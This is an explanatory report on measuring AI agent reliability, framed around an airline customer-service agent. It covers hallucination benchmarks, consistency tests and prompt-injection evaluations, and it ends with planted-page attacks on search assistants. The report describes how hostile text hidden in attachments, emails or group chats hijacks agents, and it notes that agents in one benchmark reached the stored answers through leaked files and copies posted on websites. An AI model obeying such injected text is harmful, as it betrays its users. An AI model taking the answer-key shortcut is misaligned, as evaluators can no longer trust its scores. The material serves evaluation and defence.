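| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors of the first three models and a third of Opus 4.5's. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Once the scoring rule was part of the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. (At zero, the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

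Stating the penalty also helped without the check, but unevenly. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score per question rose from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so declining all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. All four have since been superseded, but the result suggests that a line in an agent's instructions may not be enough to control its guessing.

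### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Newer models have taken *AA-Omniscience*, a test designed from the start to penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources. Models answer from memory, without documents or tools, and are told that declining is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

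With c, p, i and a for the numbers of replies in those four groups, the test has two main measures:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index, which the company now also calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100 and sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, which is far too lenient for the airline's baggage question. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not fully correct, so the number of wrong answers per 100 questions can be much lower.

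In late 2025 only three of 36 models had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Scores have risen fast since then, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists 3,000 questions. On this harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in the lead with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score is 46 because it answers 22 of every 100 questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and published hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answers about 59 right and 5 wrong.

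| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |

About a quarter of the answers Fable 5.1 gave were wrong, which is still bad, but a reader could easily take its 69% hallucination rate to mean that most of what it writes is false. The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to five of the ten questions in its third column, its 22 errors would be counted out of 27 questions instead of 32, and its rate would rise from 69% to 81%.

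Two models can also make about the same number of errors but have very different hallucination rates. On the original 6,000 questions, the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku was right 16% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 26%, or 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Fable 5.1 on the same version of the test, or 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. A customer would get about the same number of false answers from each model, but about four times as many correct answers from Fable 5.1.

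More knowledge doesn't necessarily bring more caution. Fable 5.1 gave about two more right answers per 100 than its predecessor, Fable 5, and about two more wrong ones, so its index did not move. Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points on the test over Opus 4.8, according to the technology news site The Decoder, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain. With a penalty of 1 the index can reward such a trade. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.1's 22 errors would cost it 198 points against the 68 it earned, while Gemini 4 Carbon would still finish above zero. (Neither model was told to expect such a penalty, and both might decline more if they were.)

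These differences complicate the idea that models guess because of incentives. Google and Anthropic compete on the same leaderboards, yet a model from one declines or only partly answers a third of these questions, while a model from the other attempts nearly all of them. In 2025 it was Anthropic's models that stood out for caution. Leaderboards may push every developer towards models that guess, but developers evidently have a lot of freedom in how much their models do so. The incentives are also beginning to change. The testing company's overall ranking of models now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and a low hallucination rate 5%.

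### When the model can look things up

SimpleQA, as used here, and AA-Omniscience both test memory, so their error rates don't carry over to an assistant that searches the web or reads a company's documents. The minimum error rate estimated from facts that appear only once in the training text reflects facts missing from that text, but the airline's agent is given the rulebook, so it doesn't matter whether the training text included the baggage rule.

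A model can get a fact wrong even when the relevant text is in front of it. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letters in "DEEPSEEK" when the word was in the question. An agent may read the baggage allowance for the wrong membership tier or find an outdated page. Audits of live search assistants measure how often errors like these reach the public.

Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search, and this is convincing for the part about grading. Some questions have no answer in any document. If a customer asks whether her cello can travel in the cabin and the rulebook doesn't mention instruments, a model that learned to guess in training may invent a rule. Search makes such cases rarer, but it doesn't reward the model for declining when they come up.

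A model with search must also decide when to use it. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with a poor sense of its own limits may skip a search it needs and run others it doesn't. They suggest that a cautious model with little knowledge, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit work with tools because it declines questions it can't answer. For the airline, if a look-up costs one cent and reliably finds the baggage rule, and a wrong answer costs $50, answering from memory makes sense only above 99.98% confidence. The agent should therefore look up the rule every time, and its designers can have the scaffold do this automatically instead of leaving the choice to the model.

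### The cost of declining too often

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate among the leaders on AA-Omniscience v1.1, at 4%, which means at most four wrong answers per 100 questions. But its net score is below the top three, and the two figures together imply that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. An agent like that may be little help to a customer when no clerk is on duty.

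Whether a more cautious model is worth using depends on the relative costs of refusals and wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon makes about 17 fewer errors per 100 questions than Fable 5.1 but leaves about 26 more without a full answer, so Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a refusal costs at least two-thirds as much as a wrong answer. With a clerk available at $1.50 a question, Gemini 4 Carbon is cheaper if an average mistake costs more than about $2.30. The airline's questions are much easier, so both models would make fewer errors and decline less often, but the airline can make the same comparison with its own counts.

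When no clerk is available, the agent should answer at a lower level of confidence. If being turned away costs the customer $10 in time and trouble, and a wrong answer about bags still costs $50, the agent should answer when it is more than 80% sure, compared with 97% during office hours. It could also give the answer with a warning and a link to the rule. The tests score each response only as right, wrong or declined, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

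### Whether a model's confidence is good enough to use

A 97% threshold is useful only if the agent can tell an answer that is 97% likely to be right from one that is 90% likely. The SimpleQA results suggest that models are fairly good at telling which of their answers are more reliable. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions when it was told nothing about the scoring. When it was told always to give its best guess, it got about 6 more right per 100 questions and 56 more wrong. The answers it had held back were therefore right only about one time in ten, so it was sensible to decline. Depending on the model, between a fifth and a third of the answers removed by the consistency check were correct, which was also well below the rate among those it let through.

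Judging the actual level of confidence is harder, as the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 show. The consistency check does not solve this, because a model can make the same mistake twice. After the check, Gemini 3 Pro answered 70 of every 100 questions and got 61 right. That is 87%, up from 72% but still short of the 90% needed at a penalty of 9.

Published calibration scores are only a partial guide to reliability. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly and still be perfectly calibrated if it gave each answer 0% confidence. For an unattended agent, it also matters whether low confidence stops it from sending the answer. Confidence about a whole task, such as rebooking a family of four, needs separate tests.

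The airline should therefore set the cut-off from its own records instead of trusting the percentage a model reports. It could run the agent on 1,000 past policy questions with known answers, sort them by the agent's confidence, and see how often the answers at each level were right. It should apply the threshold to each level separately, because the overall average can meet it even when the least confident answers do not. If the agent is right on 99% of 900 questions and on 80% of the 100 it is least sure about, its overall accuracy is 97.1%, just above the 97% threshold for baggage questions. But at $50 each, the 20 errors in the uncertain group cost $1,000, and a clerk could have answered all 100 questions for $150.

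## Controlled tests of whether agents succeed every time

In a controlled test, researchers give an agent the same invented task several times and then change one condition at a time, such as the customer's wording. Rabanser and colleagues, who proposed the four dimensions of reliability, ran such tests at Princeton University on 15 models.

### How the Princeton tests worked

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model was tested on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct results. One was GAIA, which has 165 questions that take several steps, such as finding a web page, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. People typically get more than 90% right. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the stored one, apart from small differences in formatting.

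The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, an earlier flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up and changes a small database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

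Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. They then repeated the tasks with one thing changed:

- Wording: GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences of a hurried person. In τ-bench, the simulated customer kept up this style for the whole conversation.
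- Faults: each tool call had a 20% chance of running into a technical fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Data formats: the names of fields and tool inputs changed, and a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked records of the runs for broken rules and graded how serious each one was.

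### The twelve metrics

All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
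| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with faults, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Data formats | Success rate with changed formats, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Wording | Success rate with reworded requests, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
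| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

If p is the share of successful runs of one task, the outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)²

For each task, the metric is 1 if every run succeeds (p = 1), 0.36 if four runs in five succeed (p = 0.8), and 0 if half do (p = 0.5). It is also 1 if every run fails, because it measures only whether the result repeats. The formula rescales the chance that two runs agree, so that 50% agreement becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. At p = 0.8, two runs agree 68% of the time, which gives 0.36. An agent's score is the average over all tasks.

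An agent that rated its confidence at random would score 0.5 on discrimination. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 on a task it gets right and 0.19 on one it gets wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability by averaging an agent's scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. To get the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from one. An agent that does the worst possible harm in one task out of 100 therefore still scores 0.99.

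### Corrections to the formula and the test software

The researchers' first formula for outcome consistency contained a mistake. Princeton's *Methodology* gave it as 1 − s²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of runs that succeeded and s² is the sample variance of the results. For five pass-or-fail runs, s² always equals 1.25 × p(1 − p), so the formula gave −0.25 whenever the runs disagreed. The software changed that to 0, which gave a task with four successes the same score as one with three.

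Four readers noticed the problem, and Princeton now explains the correction on its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of the results. The old scores still show the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

The corrected score is slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but it would average 0.2 over five runs because the results often split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance. The Princeton researchers chose a formula that describes the runs they observed, not one that estimates the results of further runs.

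The researchers also found three ways for agents to get at the GAIA answers. A folder the agent could open contained a file with the answer. Some file paths included the benchmark's name, which could reveal that the task was a test. In many cases, agents had gone straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers closed all three routes. They also fixed a fault that had lowered scores, in which missing software made agents fail every task with an Excel file.

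### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy (the share of runs that succeed) rose steadily over two years of model releases, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest this is because agents can fail in more ways on GAIA's open-ended tasks, although the benchmarks may also differ in difficulty.

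On the tracker in late November 2026, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrower partly because the lowest-scoring agent already had 0.69, which left room for an improvement of at most 0.31. The most reliable agent achieved 58% of that possible improvement, while the most accurate agent achieved 76% of the possible improvement from 17% to 100%. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by less than the raw figures suggest. Results for particular models are more convincing evidence of the lag. Princeton reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

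Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low for all models. The best score on the tracker is 0.87 and the worst is 0.55. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run has the same result and either 0.36 or 0.04 if the results are mixed. A score of 0.87 therefore means that results were mixed on between 14% and 20% of tasks, and a score of 0.55 means between 47% and 70%. If 14% of the airline's requests were like this, the outcome would depend on chance for about 1,400 customers a week.

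Agents usually chose similar kinds of action in each run but took them in a different order. A different order can be harmless when an agent looks up two flights, but it matters a great deal whether the agent gets the customer's consent before or after it changes her booking. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to solve a task. Consistency alone is no reason to trust an agent. The least accurate agent on the tracker has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, presumably because it fails the same tasks every time.

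Most agents had robustness scores close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed, but their scores for reworded requests ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent that scores 0.76 loses about a quarter of its successes when requests are reworded. Most leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead the agent to run the wrong web search.

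The result for faults is weaker than it looks. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent, and the three retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Only about one fault in ten reaches the agent, so agents had to deal with errors on roughly 2% of their tool calls.

**Predictability.** Newer models, especially Anthropic's, are better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. The tracker's most accurate agent, which succeeds 80% of the time, has a discrimination score of 0.54. If the airline sent that agent's least confident cases to a clerk, it would catch barely more errors than if it picked cases at random.

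Even on τ-bench, the improvement may not be of much use. When the researchers set aside the tasks on which an agent was least confident, most models did no better on the rest than if tasks had been removed at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. An airline that wants to block actions when confidence is low needs the rating before the tool call, but the researchers asked for it only after the agent had finished, which is too late to stop a refund.

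Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. In τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Of the two most accurate agents on the tracker, one broke a rule on about 1% of tasks and the other on about 3%. For the airline, those rates would mean 100 and 300 violations a week.

The newest model on the tracker is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Models have improved quickly since then, and the table does not cover Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.1.

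### Broken tools and unclear requests

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under much more severe tool failures. The test used 161 of the benchmark's 300 tasks, most of them office work with simulated services such as email, calendars and support tickets. Three models attempted each task three times, while every call to a service had a chance of failing or stalling for a few seconds. The researchers raised this chance in steps from zero to 60%.

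The share of tasks solved at least once in three tries (pass@3) hardly changed, but the share solved in all three (pass^3) fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, with its pass^3 falling from about 71% to 56.5%. Ye and colleagues conclude that faults damage consistency far more than peak capability. But part of this difference is arithmetic. If an agent's chance of solving each task on a single try fell from 90% to 80%, its pass@3 would drop only from 99.9% to 99.2%, while its pass^3 would drop from 73% to 51%.

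Retrying doesn't help when the tools work but the request is unclear. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent receives an email request to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people named Zhang. The agent should ask which one. Three of 14 models passed all three runs, and nine scored zero every time because they picked a Zhang and sent the message. No model passed any run of another task, in which the to-do list has work due on days that are already full in the calendar.

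*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined rewording and faults in one experiment, with 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% with the original wording (5 failures in 160 runs) to 88.1% with the most heavily altered wording (19 failures in 160 runs). The altered requests were also harder, because they contained irrelevant details and corrections partway through. An agent that paused to reflect on its failures recovered from 67% of faults, while a simpler one recovered from 81%. These figures are only suggestive, because the experiment used so few tasks and two models that are now old.

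### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' desktop agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries but only 36% every time. To test one likely cause, randomness in the model's choice of words, they removed it from three small models. Two became more reliable, but the third, a Qwen model, got worse, and the share of tasks it solved in all three tries fell from 22% to 17%. All three models still failed some tasks that they had solved in another run.

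When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen that should not have affected the tasks, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three tries also fell, from 61% to 56%.

Clearer instructions helped more consistently. The researchers rewrote each task to spell out what counted as success, and the share of tasks solved in all three tries rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude, and from 36% to 38% for Kimi, a Chinese model. They took the added details from the scripts that grade the tasks, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent what the test checks. Real customers have no such script, but an agent can ask them for missing details, such as which flight they meant.

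After two rounds of plans drawn from earlier attempts, GPT-5's score rose from 58% to 65%, but Claude's fell slightly. The researchers suspect that their software described Claude's attempts incompletely, because Claude often worked by writing code, whose effects do not appear on the screen.

A narrower remedy is to find out how an agent usually fails and have the scaffold intervene at that point. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) tried this on 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands into a computer. In one typical failure, the agent set up a server, confirmed that it worked and finished, but the server shut down when the agent's session ended. Under their rule, when an agent in this situation tries to finish, the scaffold tells it to restart the server so that it keeps running, and then to test it again. The airline could write a similar rule to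 hold back the message "your refund is on its way" until the refund call has succeeded.

Agarwal and Jain tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which they call Luna, Terra and Sol. They ran each task twice with the rules and twice without.

| Version | Solved both times, without rules | Solved both times, with rules | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 50.6% | 54.0% | −5% |
| Terra | 55.2% | 60.9% | +1% |
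| Sol | 64.4% | 73.6% | +48% |

For Sol, the share of tasks solved at least once rose by only 1.2 points, so the rules mostly turned occasional successes into repeated ones. Sol's rules were broader and intervened on 81 of the 87 tasks, which explains the higher cost. The average success rate rose for all three versions, but none of the increases was statistically significant on its own.

A randomised experiment with Terra tested whether the content of the rules mattered or whether any interruption would help as much. On the 14 tasks that the rules covered, Terra succeeded in 17 of 28 runs with the rules and 11 of 28 without them. It succeeded in 10 of 28 when the scaffold interrupted at the same moments but gave only general advice to review the work. With general instructions to verify or to reconsider, it succeeded in 11 and 12 runs, respectively. The rules' advantage of 25 percentage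 points over the general advice had a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The rules came from failures on the same benchmark, so the experiment shows that specific advice can prevent known failures, but not that it helps with new ones. An airline would have to write its own rules from its own failures. Agarwal and Jain co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that applies such rules, so they have a financial interest in the result, but they published the rules and the outcome of every run.

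### How far to trust the numbers

The Princeton tests include only 26 customer service tasks. Even if an agent passed all of them, the 3/n rule would only show that it fails on at most about 11% of such tasks. Running each task five times is not equivalent to running 130 independent tests. These tests can reveal that an agent is erratic, but they can't show that it is reliable enough to pay refunds on its own.

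Flawed answer keys distort some metrics more than others. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the 26 sound tasks with results on the full set of 50. Nearly all agents scored better on accuracy, predictability and safety on the sound tasks, but consistency and robustness did not change systematically. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it has solved the task and is rightly confident.

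Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, and another might produce different results. Settings within one scaffold can matter just as much. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32% of the office tasks in all three tries when allowed little reasoning before acting, and 56% when allowed the most. GPT-5.4 stayed between 58% and 62%. The airline should therefore test the exact configuration it plans to run, since a cheaper setting may make the agent much less reliable.

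The choice of model to play the client may also affect results. Claw-Eval includes 38 consultations in which a language model plays a client and reveals key facts only if the agent asks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68% of these in all three tries when another copy of the same model played the client and graded the answers. It passed 63% with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles and 50% with GPT-5.4. Since the client and the grader changed together, it isn't clear which caused the difference. Opus 4.6 ranked first among the three models tested each time, so its first place is more reliable than the percentages.

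Graders can also miss violations. Ye and colleagues gave a language model the grading rules and complete transcripts of runs, then compared its verdicts with those of a system that also automatically checked the logs of every simulated service. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations the system found. Two people who reviewed these 12 cases without knowing the verdicts agreed with the system on all of them. Giving the model the logs did not help. The Princeton safety scores depend on a model grader, GPT-4o, so they may be too high. If GPT-4o missed violations at the same rate, an agent with a measured violation rate of 2% would have a true rate of 3.6%, although a different grader on different tasks could miss more or fewer.

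### Whether capability will make reliability irrelevant

One objection to this approach is that reliability is not really separate from capability. A model that always succeeds is consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming 100% confidence. On this view, developers should make models more capable, which will also make them more reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and current agents are far from that. When an agent is less than perfectly accurate, its accuracy alone does not show whether it fails the same tasks in every run or different ones each time. The researchers expect agents to keep falling short of perfect accuracy, because people design harder benchmarks as models improve.

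The tracker gives the objection some support. Its four most reliable agents are also its four most accurate. Accuracy and reliability are less closely related lower in the table, where an agent with 28% accuracy has a higher reliability score than one with 53%.

Models that can solve the same share of tasks can differ in how reliably they solve them. In Claw-Eval, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 80.8% of the office tasks at least once in three tries. Opus 4.6 solved 70.8% in all three tries, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 55.9%.

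In Agarwal and Jain's tests of three GPT-5.6 versions, greater capability made the agent more dependable overall but did not reduce the number of tasks on which its success was a matter of luck. Without the rules, the weakest version failed 27 of the 87 tasks both times, while the strongest failed only 12. The number solved both times rose from 44 to 56, but the number solved exactly once also rose, from 16 to 19.

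The argument about ever harder benchmarks is less convincing for a particular business. The airline's customers don't ask harder questions when researchers write harder tests, so an agent could approach perfect accuracy on baggage questions while still failing a third of GAIA. But agents can also be unreliable at simple work. On Claw-Eval's easiest office tasks, such as basic scheduling or querying a single service, the best model in the published comparison succeeded in all three tries on only 75% of them. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 reached about the same figure across office tasks of all difficulties, up from 71% for Opus 4.6.

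## Tests with hostile text in what the agent reads

The simulated customers in the Princeton tests made honest requests, and the tool faults were random. A real airline must also expect people who want its agent to fail. Prompt injection tests measure how often an attacker can control an agent by writing some of the text it reads.

### Why a document can act as an instruction

A booking program keeps commands separate from data, so it doesn't treat a passenger named Cancel as a command to cancel. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) emphasises that a language model has no such separation, because instructions and data reach it as one stream of text. The model is trained to follow instructions in plain language, and a document it reads can contain such instructions. The scaffold can label each part of the text with its source, and the model usually follows these labels,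 but not always.

Mislabelling the source of a text can leave an agent highly vulnerable to attack. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent with access to its user's email, chats and files. OpenClaw's software labelled emails and files as tool results, but it labelled messages from anyone in a group chat as if the user had written them. All 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded with all five models tested.

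Suppose the airline lets its agent open attachments. An insured customer asks to cancel because of illness and attaches a doctor's certificate. The file also contains text addressed to the agent, perhaps hidden from human readers. The customer may have added it to get a larger refund than the rules allow, or the file may come from a fake travel agency that wants the customer's money or personal details. The attacker doesn't need access to the airline's systems because the agent already has it.

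A clerk might wonder why a medical certificate mentioned refunds. If nobody watches the agent work, people may read only its reply, and an attacker can try to control that too.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, attacked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic paid for the work and published the results in its product announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In Claude Code's auto mode, software scans what the agent reads for hostile instructions and checks each action before it runs, instead of asking the user. Codex has a similar setting called Auto-review.

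The testers wrote 72 scenarios, which they did not show to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of private data. The testers used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July.

| Model | Protection setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
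| Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, these rates mean 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts. If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it means two successes in 2,160. The Claude models were hard to hijack even without auto mode, so the test could show very little about how much protection auto mode adds.

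In some tasks the agent read text from tools, and in others it worked in a browser through screenshots. Attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded more often in the browser. Auto mode stopped every attack in both kinds of task.

The evaluation left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension, because Trajectory Labs connected both agents to Chrome with its own software. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The testers had refined their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the models in the table faced the individually tailored attacks that a determined attacker would use.

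### Measurements by other researchers

University researchers have found much higher rates of successful attacks, mostly with older models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Vanderbilt University, tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks, with hostile text in places such as files and program output. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. GPT-5 followed the attacker's instructions in 26.3% of its runs but completed the user's task in 94.3%, so a user who checked only the finished work would often have noticed nothing wrong.

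Whether an attack worked depended heavily on the scaffold. When the Vanderbilt researchers repeated 456 successful attacks on the same models inside Claude Code or Codex, only 22% worked again.

LivePI's results for email and local files are closer to the airline's problem. Each model faced 50 attacks of each kind.

| Model | Email | Local files | All 169 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0% | 10.7% |
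| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 12% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 34% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 50% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 30% | 29.6% |

GLM-5 resisted most hostile emails but followed the instructions in half of the hostile files. An airline that tested its agent only with emails would learn little about how it handles attachments.

These figures do not contradict Anthropic's, because the models, attacks and scaffolds all differ. Results for one company's products can vary just as widely. VentureBeat reported that attacks hijacked Anthropic's browser agent in 31% of scenarios before its safeguards engaged. A success rate applies to a particular set of attacks on a particular system, not to the model in general.

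### When attackers can try again

A customer who gets a wrong answer usually asks once or twice more. An attacker can send a thousand attachments and needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 63% if each has a 0.1% chance of success, and 99.996% if each has a 1% chance. To keep the overall chance below 1%, the airline would need to limit the attacks' success rate to about one in 100,000.

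Real attempts are not independent, which helps the defender at first. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and 20.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, 38% would have succeeded. Evidently, some targets withstand repeated attempts while others fail quickly. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts.

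Attack attempts are not independent, so an attacker can often reuse an attack that has worked once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

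Although attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The competition made attacks easier than usual, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. It also wasn't fully independent of the industry. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. Overall, attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen. Trajectory Labs found the opposite for OpenAI's model, so an airline can't assume that either channel is safer.

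### What zero successes in 720 attempts proves

If none of 720 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate would be below about 0.42%, with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. At a rate of 0.42%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

The 720 attempts were also ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. If a model that resists a scenario once always resists it, the other nine attempts add no information, and the bound rises to 3/72, or about 4.2%. The right bound is probably between this and the bound for 720 independent attempts. A standard correction divides 720 by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 131 independent attempts, and the bound is about 2.3%.

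In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. Zorz also reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

Even the wider bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Attackers who adapt their methods have broken defences that stopped every attack in fixed tests. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that its researchers ran hostile code through Claude Code in auto mode with several models, including Sonnet 5, which had a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to hijack an email assistant failed. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed, and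 that caution seems right for the Trajectory Labs result too.

### Planted pages

An attacker can also mislead an assistant without giving it any instruction. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a contest he had invented. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim as fact, he said in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. OpenAI and Google told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

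According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the trick took about 20 minutes, and almost nobody searches for the topic. The topic's obscurity matters because a false page has little competition when no reliable page covers the same question. A Business Insider journalist tried to take Germain's title with a page of her own and failed. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages, including his BBC article debunking the claim, had already repeated his version.

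Guerra, Jobe and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested this more systematically in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). They invented 56 harmless topics, published one page about each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their pages appeared in 31% of the answers. When an assistant used or cited a page, it gave a warning only 26.8% of the time, and sceptical questions helped only slightly.

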